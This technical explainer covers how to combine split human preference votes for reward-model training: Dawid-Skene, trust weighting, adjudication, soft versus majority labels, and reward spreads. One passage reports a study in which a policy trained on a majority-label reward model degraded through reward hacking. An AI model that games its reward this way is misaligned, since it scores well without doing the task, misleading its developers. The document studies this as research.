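Majority voting corrects mistakes only to the extent that annotators make them independently. Suppose each annotator is right 84% of the time overall, but on 10% of pairs the camera angle hides a dropped object and everyone picks the wrong clip. On the remaining pairs, each is independently right 93% of the time. A majority of three is then right on 89% of all pairs, compared with 93% if all errors were independent, and adding annotators cannot raise it above 90%.

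*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) has the largest set of human votes on trajectory pairs. The researchers trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk or run, and collected 50 votes on every pair, for a total of about 280,000 votes from 2,033 people. People could choose either clip, call them equal, or answer "cannot tell". The researchers used the most common answer as the label and discarded the pair if that answer was "cannot tell".

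In the first round, the crowd's label matched the simulator's own reward on only 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. If the voters had made independent mistakes, a majority of 50 would have been right on over 90% of pairs, even if each person were right only 60% of the time. Part of the gap comes from ties, which appear in the crowd's labels but not in the simulator's.

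The rest should not be counted as errors by the crowd, because after that first round, agents trained on the crowd's labels did better than agents trained on the simulator's. In the walking task, for example, the crowd's labels led to 87% of the return of an agent trained directly on the true reward, against 69% with the simulator's labels. The clips at this stage showed mostly random movement, and the researchers suggest that the crowd's ties helped, because the simulator picked a winner even when the two clips hardly differed.

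The order reversed later in training. From the last round of labelling onwards, agents trained on the crowd's labels earned 61% of the true-reward agent's return for standing, 80% for walking and 53% for running. Agents trained on the simulator's labels earned 96%, 91% and 60%. The gap was largest for standing, even though each pair received fifty votes and agreement had risen from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last.

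Some developers buy extra votes so they can discard pairs that annotators disagree on. Metcalf and colleagues also tested this by training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 random pairs, or the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement.

| Training pairs | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random pairs | 66% | 87% | 101% |
| 100 with the most agreement | 55% | 56% | 108% |
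| 100 with the least agreement | 44% | 49% | 87% |

The percentages compare each agent's return with that of an agent trained on the true reward. Random pairs were clearly better than high-agreement pairs for walking, and the difference for running was within a standard deviation. Perhaps the pairs that everyone agrees on are so obvious that the reward model learns little from them. The experiment covers only the first round, and 27 pairs appeared in both the highest and lowest groups. Still, it does not support paying for votes just to filter the data.

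### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote also gives every annotator the same weight. Suppose one annotator who is right 95% of the time picks the left clip, and two who are right 70% of the time pick the right clip. If their mistakes are independent, the odds in favour of the left clip are

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.30 \times 0.30}{0.05 \times 0.70 \times 0.70} = 3.5,$$

so the left clip is the better one with probability 78%, although it lost the vote. The best way to combine such votes is to give each annotator a weight of $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, which is 2.94 for the first annotator and 0.85 for each of the others.

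The developer doesn't know these accuracies but can estimate them from the votes alone, using the standard method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. Their full version gives each annotator a separate error rate for every kind of answer, which is useful when some people overuse "tie". When there are only two answers and the sides are randomised, one accuracy per annotator is enough.

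Suppose A, B and C judge the same 100 pairs. All three agree on 60. A is outvoted on 5 pairs, B on 10 and C on 25. The method starts by treating the majority as correct, which gives A an accuracy of 95%, B 90% and C 75%.

It then uses these accuracies to reconsider every pair. When B and C outvote A, the probability that B and C are right is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90 \times 0.75}{0.05 \times 0.90 \times 0.75 + 0.95 \times 0.10 \times 0.25} = 0.59.$$

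The method first assumed that the majority was right on these pairs, but now gives it only a slightly better than even chance. It then recalculates each annotator's accuracy using these probabilities as partial credit, so A gets 0.41 of a point for each pair on which A was outvoted. The new accuracies are used to recalculate the probabilities for the pairs, and both steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. This procedure is called expectation-maximisation (EM).

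In the example, the estimated accuracies settle at 98% for A, 86% for B and 71% for C. The probability that B and C are right when they outvote A falls to 21%, so the final label on those five pairs is A's answer.

This can look like getting something for nothing, but the information comes from the pattern of agreement. If two annotators have accuracies $a_i$ and $a_j$ and make independent mistakes, their raw agreement $P_{ij}$ satisfies

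$$2P_{ij}-1 = (2a_i-1)(2a_j-1).$$

A and B agree on 85% of pairs, A and C on 70%, and B and C on 65%, so the left-hand sides are 0.70, 0.40 and 0.30. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $(2a_A-1)^2 = 0.93$, so A's accuracy is 98%, which matches the EM estimate. A gets the highest estimate because B and C both agree with A more than they agree with each other.

The equation has another solution, in which all three accuracies are below 50% (2%, 14% and 29%) and the minority is right wherever the majority was right in the first solution. Both solutions fit the votes equally well. Starting from the majority vote leads to the first solution, so the method assumes that most annotators are better than chance.

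It also assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair. If B and C share a misunderstanding, their agreement makes both look accurate. The estimates need many votes, and in the 2,000-judgment plan described earlier, each annotator sees only 30 overlap pairs. Even with known correct answers, an accuracy of 84% would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so a plain majority vote is probably safer for that plan.

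### Weighted votes in simulated crowds

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) tested whether weighting votes this way produces better agents. It used a related method called the spectral meta-learner, which also estimates reliability without correct answers. The method computes the covariance between every two annotators' answers and uses the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix as the annotators' weights. The clip with the larger weighted total becomes the label. Under the same independence assumption, the covariance between two annotators is the product $(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$ from the equation above, so annotators who agree more with the rest get larger weights.

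All the annotators were simulated. Most had error rates between 15% and 40%, which the researchers chose to resemble the 12% to 37% that an earlier study found in people. The researchers generated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 members, 100 of each size. The weighted vote made fewer errors than the majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. The advantage was larger in crowds whose members differed more in accuracy, as we would expect, since equally accurate annotators should get equal weights.

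Chhan and colleagues then trained agents on three simulated robot tasks with labels from two crowds of 15. Weighting the votes reduced label errors by about 4 points in one crowd, and agents trained on those weighted votes earned higher returns on all three tasks. In the other crowd, weighting barely changed the labels and made little difference to the agents. The researchers think small improvements add up, because a better reward model leads to better behaviour and so to more useful pairs in the next round. They ran each method ten times and left out the two best and two worst runs, so the curves show less variation than a developer would see.

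The method needs every annotator to judge every pair, so a crowd of 15 makes 15 judgments per label. The study shows how to combine votes that a developer already has, but it doesn't test whether collecting them is better than using the same number of judgments to label 15 times as many pairs.

### Learning rewards and trust together

A developer can estimate annotators' reliability without giving the same pair to several people, by comparing each person's answers with the predictions of a reward model trained on the group's answers. If the model has learned from nine annotators that upright robots are better, its predictions will probably conflict with the answers of a tenth who keeps choosing fallen robots, even if nobody else saw those pairs.

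Shejole and Agarwal (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, multiply the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number for each worker's competence. They fit rewards and competences with EM, after adding auxiliary variables that replace the logistic function with an easier Gaussian calculation. They report that the method beats several baselines and works well with spammers and adversarial workers. It scores a fixed list of items, so it can't by itself give a reward to a new trajectory.

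Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, apply the same idea to a neural-network reward model for trajectories. Annotator $k$ gets a trust value $\alpha_k$, and the probability of choosing the first clip becomes

$$P_k(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(\alpha_k\, d),$$

where $d$ is the reward gap. A trust value of 1 gives the ordinary formula. At 0 the model expects the annotator to choose at random and learns nothing from the answer. At −1 it expects the annotator to choose the worse clip.

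Negative trust makes a consistently wrong annotator useful. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is now

$$\alpha_k\bigl[\sigma(\alpha_k d) - y\bigr].$$

When the gap is 0 and a trusted annotator ($\alpha = 1$) chooses the first clip, the slope is $1 \times (0.5 - 1) = -0.5$, and training raises the first clip's reward. If an annotator with $\alpha = -1$ chooses the second clip, the slope is $-1 \times (0.5 - 0) = -0.5$, which has the same effect. An annotator who has misread the question as "Which is worse?" therefore supplies as much information as a careful one, once $\alpha$ accounts for the mistake.

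Training adjusts the trust values along with the rewards. A trust value rises when an annotator's answers match the current reward gaps and falls when they contradict them. Like the Dawid-Skene method, this method has a mirror-image solution, since reversing every reward and every trust value leaves the predictions unchanged. An agent trained on the reversed rewards would learn to do the task as badly as possible.

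To avoid this, Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in every annotator and a reward of zero for everything, so that the majority decides the initial direction. In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who reversed every preference, this start led to the correct solution in all 200 runs, compared with only 36% for a large random starting reward. With one reliable annotator and three who reversed every preference, the zero-reward start always led to the wrong solution.

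The same paper reports results for agents on simulated tasks, again with simulated annotators. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a target. With three reliable annotators and one whose labels were reversed, the paper's method succeeded about 85% of the time. A standard algorithm that weights all annotators equally stayed near zero, and one that filters out suspicious labels succeeded roughly half as often as the paper's method. When the fourth annotator answered at random instead, every method learned something and the gap between them was smaller.

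A reversed annotator could be more useful than a random one. With two reliable annotators, two random ones and 500 comparisons, a simulated walker earned a return of 533 when the fifth annotator was reversed and 263 when the fifth was also random. The advantage appeared in three of the four matched cases and had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

The researchers also compared their method with a version of Dawid-Skene attached to the same network, in which each annotator reports the model's preferred answer with a fixed probability. This version learned more slowly and levelled off at a return of about 850, compared with 950 for their method. It then became unstable. The comparison used only one task and one mix of annotators, so it isn't strong evidence against Dawid-Skene in general.

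For a developer, the main attraction is that each annotator in these agent experiments judged different pairs, so the budget can go to single votes on many pairs, an approach supported by the comparison at the start of this section. But the paper's proof that the votes determine the trust values requires overlapping pairs, so it doesn't guarantee the experimental results. Real annotators also rarely reverse every answer. When a simulated annotator reversed only some answers, the model learned to ignore that annotator instead of inverting the votes.

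A cheaper way to find an annotator whose votes are reversed is to include 20 pairs with an obvious winner. Someone who gets only 2 of them right has probably misunderstood the buttons, and the developer can ask them whether they did.

### When the minority isn't wrong

All these methods assume that there is one correct order and that annotators who depart from it are making mistakes. They can give badly wrong results if some annotators have different preferences.

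The developer's choice of pairs can change how much the model trusts an annotator, even if the annotator's preferences stay the same. Suppose three annotators always prefer the faster robot and a fourth always prefers the steadier one. If speed and steadiness conflict in 20% of pairs, the fourth agrees with the others on 80% and looks slightly careless. If they conflict in half the pairs, the fourth seems to be guessing, and the model will tend to give their answers little weight. If they conflict in 70%, the fourth agrees with the others on 30%, and the model is likely to assign them negative trust. It will then count each of their votes for a steady robot as evidence that the robot is bad.

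Chhan and colleagues produced this situation with simulated annotators. Eleven preferred a hopping robot that moved forward, and four preferred one that jumped high. Early in training, when the robot tended to do one at the expense of the other, the minority's weights mostly had the opposite sign from the majority's. A negative weight in the vote formula reverses an annotator's answer. After more training, the robot did both well or both badly, so the two groups gave the same answers and the weights no longer separated them. A developer who checks for minorities only on pairs like these will conclude there are none.

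The weights are more useful for grouping people than for reversing votes. In a simulated crowd of 150, the researchers sorted people into two groups by weight and combined the votes within each group. The resulting labels had error rates of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority, which would be low enough to train a separate reward model for each. Real groups are unlikely to separate so cleanly, because people also make mistakes and many care about both speed and height.

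Before using a negative weight, the developer should therefore look at the pairs that produced it. An annotator who has reversed the buttons will choose even a robot that has fallen over and achieved nothing, but one with different priorities will reject that robot and disagree with the others only where the criteria conflict.

Some evidence suggests that mixed preferences cause problems in real data. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five active learning methods, in which the reward model chooses which pairs to label. With simulated labels, three of the five learned significantly faster from pairs they chose than from random pairs. Zhou and Biyik repeated the test with real labels from Uni-RLHF, a public collection of crowd-sourced feedback (Yuan et al., 2023). No method predicted the crowd's answers well, and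 none did better with pairs it chose than with random pairs.

Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowd contained people with different preferences, which a model of a single annotator can't represent. They didn't test this explanation. The crowd may also have made more mistakes than the simulated annotators, who were wrong on roughly 5% to 15% of pairs, or the methods may have chosen pairs that were too close for people to judge. Repeated pairs and annotator identities would help separate these explanations. Until someone separates them, a developer who uses a crowd shouldn't count on active learning to reduce the number of labels.

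### Sending split votes to a senior reviewer

A developer can also use adjudication, which means asking someone to review the pair again instead of calculating which annotators to trust. Adjudication works best when the question has a factual answer that some annotators missed.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used adjudication for recordings of agents that operate computers. Annotators judged whether the agent had completed its task in a single run, rather than comparing two runs. Three people independently read every screenshot, thought and action. If they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together and reached a decision by discussion. The reviewers could overrule the majority or discard the run. The final set contains 1,019 runs and took roughly 800 hours of human work, or about 47 minutes for each run kept.

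Suppose three annotators each have a 70% chance of noticing the decisive step in a run, and judge the run correctly only if they notice it. A majority vote is then wrong on 22% of runs. If senior reviewers settle split votes and never miss the step, the verdict is wrong only when all three annotators miss it, which happens on 2.7% of runs, but the reviewers have to judge 63% of runs. If each annotator's chance of noticing is only 40%, all three miss the step on 22% of runs, and the reviewers don't see those runs because the votes are unanimous. The developer should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of the unanimous cases.

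Adjudication is less suitable for matters of taste. If annotators disagree about which walk looks more natural, a senior reviewer's decision is one more opinion that overrules the rest. The dataset will look consistent, but it will reflect the reviewer's taste on the pairs where annotators disagreed.

The final verdict should go in a new row so that the original votes are kept. In Plan-RewardBench, the benchmark of tool-using agents described earlier, two people audited the pairs and a third, senior annotator settled their disagreements. Wang, Hu and colleagues calculated their kappas from the two auditors' original answers, which they couldn't have done if they had kept only the final labels.

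The original votes also help identify hard cases. Sun and colleagues built a difficult test set of 284 runs, mostly from those that had divided the annotators in *OSReward*. The best of the 27 AI judges they tested scored below 70% on it, and the average was 52%, close to chance. A developer who overwrites a two-to-one vote with the reviewer's decision can't build such a set, estimate each annotator's reliability, or train on the vote shares. If the reviewer saw the three votes before deciding, the decision shouldn't count as a fourth independent vote.

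## Training on pairs where the votes are split

The developer has to decide how to use each split pair in training. Suppose three of four annotators chose the left clip and one chose the right. The developer can drop the pair, train on the majority label ($y = 1$), or train on the vote share as a soft label ($y = 0.75$). A more ambitious option is to train a reward model that predicts both the average opinion of a clip and how much opinions vary.

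All four options use the same votes, so comparing them requires no extra annotation. The choice matters most in datasets where many pairs have several votes. In the 2,000-judgment plan described earlier, only 100 of the 1,000 training pairs have three votes. If two annotators agree 80% of the time, about 30 of those 100 pairs are split, so the choice will hardly affect the reward model.

Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from language-model responses, not trajectories.

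### What the loss does with a 3–1 vote

The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the reward gap $d$ is $\sigma(d) - y$. Training raises the gap in favour of the left clip when this slope is negative and lowers it when the slope is positive.

| Treatment | Slope at a gap of 0 | Slope at a gap of 1.10 | Slope at a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority label | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
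| Soft label, 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.20 |

Training on the soft label widens the gap until it reaches 1.10, which corresponds to a 75% share, and narrows it if other pairs have pushed it further. Training on the majority label pushes the gap wider however large it already is. If the developer drops the pair, the gap depends entirely on what the network learns from other pairs.

A developer could also draw one of the four votes at random each time the pair comes up in training. On average, this has the same effect as the soft label, because the loss is linear in $y$:

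$$L(d, y) = y\,L(d, 1) + (1-y)\,L(d, 0).$$

The loss for a label of 0.75 is therefore three quarters of the loss for "first" plus one quarter of the loss for "second". The average slope from a random vote is

$$0.75\,[\sigma(d) - 1] + 0.25\,\sigma(d) = \sigma(d) - 0.75,$$

which is the slope for the soft label. The random vote only adds noise. At a gap of 0, it gives a slope of −0.5 three times in four and +0.5 once in four. The average is −0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.43. The soft label gives −0.25 every time.

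Averaging the losses from all four votes gives the soft-label loss. If the developer adds the losses instead, a pair with five votes counts more than a pair with three.

*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves the same result for any number of answer options. It also tests whether removing the noise helps, using image classifiers and photographs labelled by many people. The noisy version did slightly better when votes were scarce. With five votes per image, redrawing a vote on every pass through the data gave a loss of 0.560 against the full set of human answers, compared with 0.586 for soft labels. Each setting had only five runs, too few for any single difference to remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the classifiers could use all the votes, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.505 and 0.510, while majority labels were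 much worse, at 0.728.

This works only if the random vote changes during training. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept the same randomly drawn votes for 50 passes at a time, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669. A dataset with one stored vote per pair has the same problem, because training repeats that vote on every pass and the network can memorise it.

### How majority labels change the target

Replacing votes with majority labels changes their average. Suppose a developer has many similar pairs on which 75% of people prefer the left clip, and collects four independent votes on each. The left clip's share of the votes averages 75%. If the developer uses majority labels and drops the 2–2 ties, 94% of the remaining labels favour the left clip. Keeping only unanimous pairs raises this to 99%.

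The table gives the reward gap that fits each set of labels best.

| Share of people who prefer the left clip | Gap from soft labels | Gap from majority labels | Gap from unanimous pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.98 | 1.62 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 2.68 | 4.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5.55 | 8.79 |

Keeping only unanimous pairs multiplies every gap by exactly four, the number of votes. If a share $p$ of people prefer the left clip, the odds that a unanimous panel of four favours it are

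$$\frac{p^4}{(1-p)^4} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^4,$$

and the gap is the logarithm of the odds.

Majority labels produce gaps about 2.4 to 2.5 times as large as soft labels do. So if one set of rewards fits everyone's votes, majority labels and filtering mostly make the model overconfident. The model still ranks the clips correctly, and the developer can scale the rewards down afterwards to match fresh votes.

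When annotators want different things, majority labels and soft labels can produce different rankings. Suppose 60% of people rank three clips A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 5% rank them C, B, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. Majority labels put A first because it wins both of its comparisons. If every pair appears equally often, soft labels put B first, with a reward 0.22 higher than A's. B gets more votes in total because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last.

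Either answer is reasonable. A developer who wants the agent to do what most people would choose might prefer A, and one who wants to avoid behaviour that a large minority dislikes might prefer B. But with soft labels, the model gets one comparison wrong here, predicting that B would beat A.

Majority labels are easier to defend when the question has a factual answer. If annotators are independently right 84% of the time and either clip is equally likely to be better, a 3–1 vote means that the left clip is better with probability

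$$\frac{0.84^2}{0.84^2 + 0.16^2} = 0.965.$$

A soft label of 0.75 implies that the single dissenter represents a quarter of the population, although here the dissenter is almost certainly wrong. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes soft labels as particularly natural where the correct answer is subjective, and that seems the right place to use them.

### Split votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

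*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two collections of language-model responses to see how often disagreement reflects taste. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between the two scores as a preference.

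Agreement was low in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with quadratic-weighted kappas of 0.268 and 0.389. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Those percentages exclude pairs on which everyone answered "tie" or had only a slight preference, so they leave out some of the mildest splits.

Zhang and colleagues developed ten categories for the causes of disagreement, in four groups: underspecified requests, response style, refusals and errors. They then labelled 50 new split pairs from each dataset, allowing several causes per pair. The most common cause was length and level of detail, found in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32% respectively, underspecified requests in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%.

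The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. The evidence is suggestive, but they assigned the causes themselves and agreed with each other at a kappa of just under 0.6. They also didn't show annotators the same pairs again to see whether their preferences were stable. The categories fit robot clips poorly, since a walking robot has no formatting or answer length. They may fit the written reports that tool-using agents produce at the end of a task.

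The same paper tested whether ordinary reward models learn which pairs people disagree on. The researchers trained one Bradley-Terry model on majority labels and another on every vote, which gives the same average gradient as training on soft labels. On unanimous pairs in MultiPref, the majority-label model gave its preferred response an average probability of 79%, and the all-votes model gave 67%. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. Using every vote made the model less confident on both kinds of pair.

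Training on all the votes didn't help the model identify divisive pairs. The researchers measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a model gives a smaller reward gap to a randomly chosen divisive pair than to a randomly chosen high-agreement pair. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the majority-label model scored 0.458 and the all-votes model 0.438, so both tended to give slightly larger gaps to divisive pairs. On HelpSteer2, they scored 0.482 and 0.489.

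The loss pulls the gap on a 2–2 pair towards zero during training, but the test used 500 new pairs from each dataset, where the model had to predict the disagreement from the text alone. Perhaps divisive pairs tend to contain obvious differences, such as one response being seven times longer than the other, and the model has learned to give obvious differences a large gap. Soft labels preserve the disagreement in the training data, but a developer can't assume that small gaps on new pairs indicate disagreement.

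### Soft and majority labels in training

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares soft and majority labels most directly. The researchers trained Bradley-Terry models of different sizes on four sets of split votes about language-model responses. In one set, PersonalLLM, the ten voters were reward models. The table gives results on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

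| Training data | Parameters | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, majority | Brier, soft | Brier, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1 billion | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1 billion | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1 billion | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.252 |
| PersonalLLM | 1 billion | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.239 | 0.270 |
| MultiPref | 8 billion | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.203 | 0.244 |
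| HelpSteer2 | 8 billion | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.130 | 0.141 |

Soft labels gave better probabilities in five of the six rows and higher accuracy in four. The first row is hard to interpret because the soft-label model did worse than guessing. The results have no error bars, and on a second benchmark, PPE-P, the two kinds of label gave accuracies within about one percentage point of each other in every row. In *Diverging Preferences*, majority labels gave slightly higher accuracy, 66.3% against 64.8% on MultiPref. So soft labels probably don't make a reward model much better at picking winners, but they usually stop it from being overconfident.

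Overconfidence may matter more once an agent trains on the rewards. Fang and colleagues compared reward models trained on MultiPref with soft labels and with majority labels. The two performed similarly at choosing the best of several responses. But when a small language model was trained to maximise the reward, the one trained with the majority-label reward model soon deteriorated, as judged by a separate, stronger reward model. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, where an agent finds ways to score highly without doing the task better. This is one experiment with text, but training a robot also favours whatever behaviour the reward model overvalues.

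### Dropping the split pairs

The case for dropping split pairs is that their labels are mostly noise. If 55% of people prefer one clip, a hard label for that pair is wrong almost half the time. The developer might do better to train on pairs where the answer is clear.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with pairs of text summaries. They made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest-agreement pairs, one with the lowest-agreement pairs, one that followed the range of agreement in the full data, and one sampled at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested each model on 1,267 random pairs.

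The low-agreement set produced by far the worst reward model, which supports the case for filtering, but the mixture produced the most accurate one, ahead of the high-agreement set. When the researchers used the reward models to train a small summariser, the mixture again gave the best results, measured by overlap with reference summaries. The high-agreement model did not improve two of the three overlap scores.

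The researchers think models learn superficial differences from high-agreement pairs, because one summary in each pair is obviously worse. They also measured the rank correlation between each model's scores and expert ratings of other summaries.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
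| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

These results are weak evidence that clear pairs teach factual consistency and mixed pairs teach coherence and relevance. Gooding and Mansoor note that the random sample and the mixture had similar levels of agreement, yet their correlations with factual consistency are 0.69 and 0.35. If two such similar sets can differ by 0.34, the 0.19 difference in coherence between the mixture and the high-agreement set could easily be chance. The poor result for the low-agreement set is more convincing, because that set came last on all four measures.

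That poor result may partly reflect how training handled the split pairs. The lowest-agreement pairs included even splits, such as an 11–11 vote between two summaries, but the training loss required a winner for every pair. A soft label of 0.5 would have taught the model that the two summaries were about equally good. A 3–1 vote is also much more informative than an 11–11 vote.

A developer who drops split pairs loses most of the close comparisons, which an agent needs to keep improving once it has mastered the basics. With four votes per pair, a unanimity rule keeps 66% of the pairs on which people would divide 90/10 but only 16% of those on which they would divide 60/40. A reward model can sometimes work out a close comparison from clear ones, which makes the loss less serious. For example, a model that has learned from clear pairs that faster robots are better may correctly rank two robots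 with nearly the same speed. This works less well when a close comparison depends on something that never decides a clear one, such as a slight limp.

Filtering also removes minority views. If 25% of people prefer a steadier robot, panels of four will be unanimous on only 32% of the pairs where speed and steadiness conflict, and nearly all of those panels will favour speed. Soft labels help the minority only when a compromise is available, like clip B in the earlier example. Otherwise, they shrink the fitted reward gap, but the faster robot still has the higher reward, so an agent that maximises reward will still choose speed.

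Filtering makes more sense for test pairs than for training pairs. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive pairs from benchmarks that use a language model as the judge, because the judge picks a winner about as often when people are divided as when they agree (73.8% of divisive pairs and 73.1% of high-agreement pairs on MultiPref). A developer with enough human votes can keep the divisive pairs and report results on them separately.

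### Ranking pairs by agreement

A soft label treats a vote share as an exact target, although a share based on four votes is a rough estimate. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of the agreement levels. It assumes that a unanimous pair should have a larger reward gap than a 3–1 pair, without specifying how large either gap should be.

Let $d_1$ be the gap in favour of the chosen response in a unanimous pair, and $d_2$ the gap in favour of the chosen response in a 3–1 pair. The method ranks the unanimous pair first, the 3–1 pair second, and a fixed value of zero last. It then maximises the probability of that ranking:

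$$\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1} + e^{d_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2} + 1}.$$

The first factor is large only when $d_1$ is larger than both $d_2$ and zero. The second is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability for the 3–1 pair. When $d_1 = 2$ and $d_2 = 1$, the product is 0.49. If the gaps are swapped, so that the 3–1 pair has the larger one, the product falls to 0.22.

The researchers tested this on MultiPref, using an 8-billion-parameter model and 30 runs. To imitate ordinary data collection, they drew one of the four votes on each pair as the label, but ranked pairs by the agreement among all four. The average score on RewardBench 2, a harder version of the earlier benchmark, was 55.6%, compared with 52.6% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the drawn votes alone. When they ranked the pairs at random, the score fell to 47.7%, so the agreement levels helped.

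Kaufmann and colleagues also report that their method matched the Bradley-Terry model with about 30% fewer pairs. That would not save a developer money, because they used four votes per pair to measure agreement. At that rate, 70 pairs require 280 judgments, compared with 100 judgments for 100 pairs with one vote each. The method is attractive for data that already has several votes per pair, but this result does not justify paying for extra votes.

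Recording the chosen response separately from the level of agreement can distort soft labels. Suppose the chosen response on a 3–1 pair is the one favoured by a single randomly drawn vote. If the developer gives that response a label of 0.75, the majority's response gets 0.75 three times in four and 0.25 once in four. Its average label is 0.625, so the fitted gap is 0.51 instead of 1.10. The developer can avoid this by calculating the soft label from all the votes and always attaching it to the same response.

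ResponseRank uses only the order of the agreement levels, but the dissenter's vote stays in the data, and the method still learns the minority's choice from it. The researchers tried a version that gives such votes a negative strength. It did slightly better on held-out MultiPref pairs and slightly worse on RewardBench 2.

The experiment also suggests that networks do memorise single votes. The ordinary model's accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs fell from 74.2% after two passes through the data to 70.9% after three. But its RewardBench 2 score rose slightly during the third pass, so stopping after two would have given better accuracy on MultiPref and a slightly lower RewardBench 2 score.

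### Modelling the spread of rewards

A Bradley-Terry model can only represent a 3–1 vote as a moderate gap. It can't distinguish two clips that everyone finds similar from two that people feel strongly about in opposite directions. To represent the difference, a reward model can predict a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each clip. If people's rewards follow a normal distribution and their opinions of the two clips are independent,

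$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Comparisons alone can't determine both the means and the spreads. From a 75% share, the developer can infer only that the fraction in the brackets is 0.67. The gap could be 1 with a combined spread of 1.5, or 10 with a combined spread of 15. Fang and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and every spread by the same positive number, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the scaling problem by fixing the amount of noise in advance.

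Comparing each clip with several others narrows the possibilities. Five clips form ten pairs, so the developer has ten vote shares from which to estimate eight unknowns after fixing the level and scale. In principle, that is enough to learn which clips have the larger spreads. In most language-model datasets, though, each response appears in only one comparison.

Fang and colleagues add two anchors, which are yes-or-no labels for a single response. Each records whether the response's quality exceeds a fixed threshold, such as "acceptable" or "good". Let the thresholds be $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of exceeding them, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the corresponding normal quantiles, $\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $\Phi^{-1}(q_2)$. Then

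$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

To apply this to robot clips, we can set the thresholds at 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 84% of people call clip A acceptable and 50% call it good, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so A has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If 69% call clip B acceptable and 50% call it good, B also has a mean of 1, but its spread is 2. A direct vote between A and B would split evenly and would not show that their spreads differ.

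A developer can use the spread to make an agent more cautious by having it maximise a low quantile of the reward instead of the mean. One such quantile is the level that 75% of people's rewards exceed, which is 0.33 for A and −0.35 for B, so the agent would choose A. When Fang and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of several responses, lower quantiles led to choices that their stronger reward model scored higher.

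Anchors also improved many of the benchmark results. For models with 8 billion parameters trained on MultiPref data, accuracy on RewardBench was 72.6% for the soft-label Bradley-Terry model, 78.3% for the model with a mean and a spread, and 82.9% when the researchers added anchors from an existing reward model. On HelpSteer2, accuracy was almost the same with these anchors (88.0%) as without them (88.2%).

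Part of the improvement may come from copying a stronger model rather than from modelling disagreement. The anchors came from an existing reward model or from language-model judges, all of which scored between 82% and 93% on RewardBench. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to give the Bradley-Terry model the same extra labels. Each response's anchor labels also came from a single automated score, so they fix the scale but can't directly show how much people disagree about that response. A developer with human annotators could do better by asking several people both threshold questions about each clip in the overlap set.

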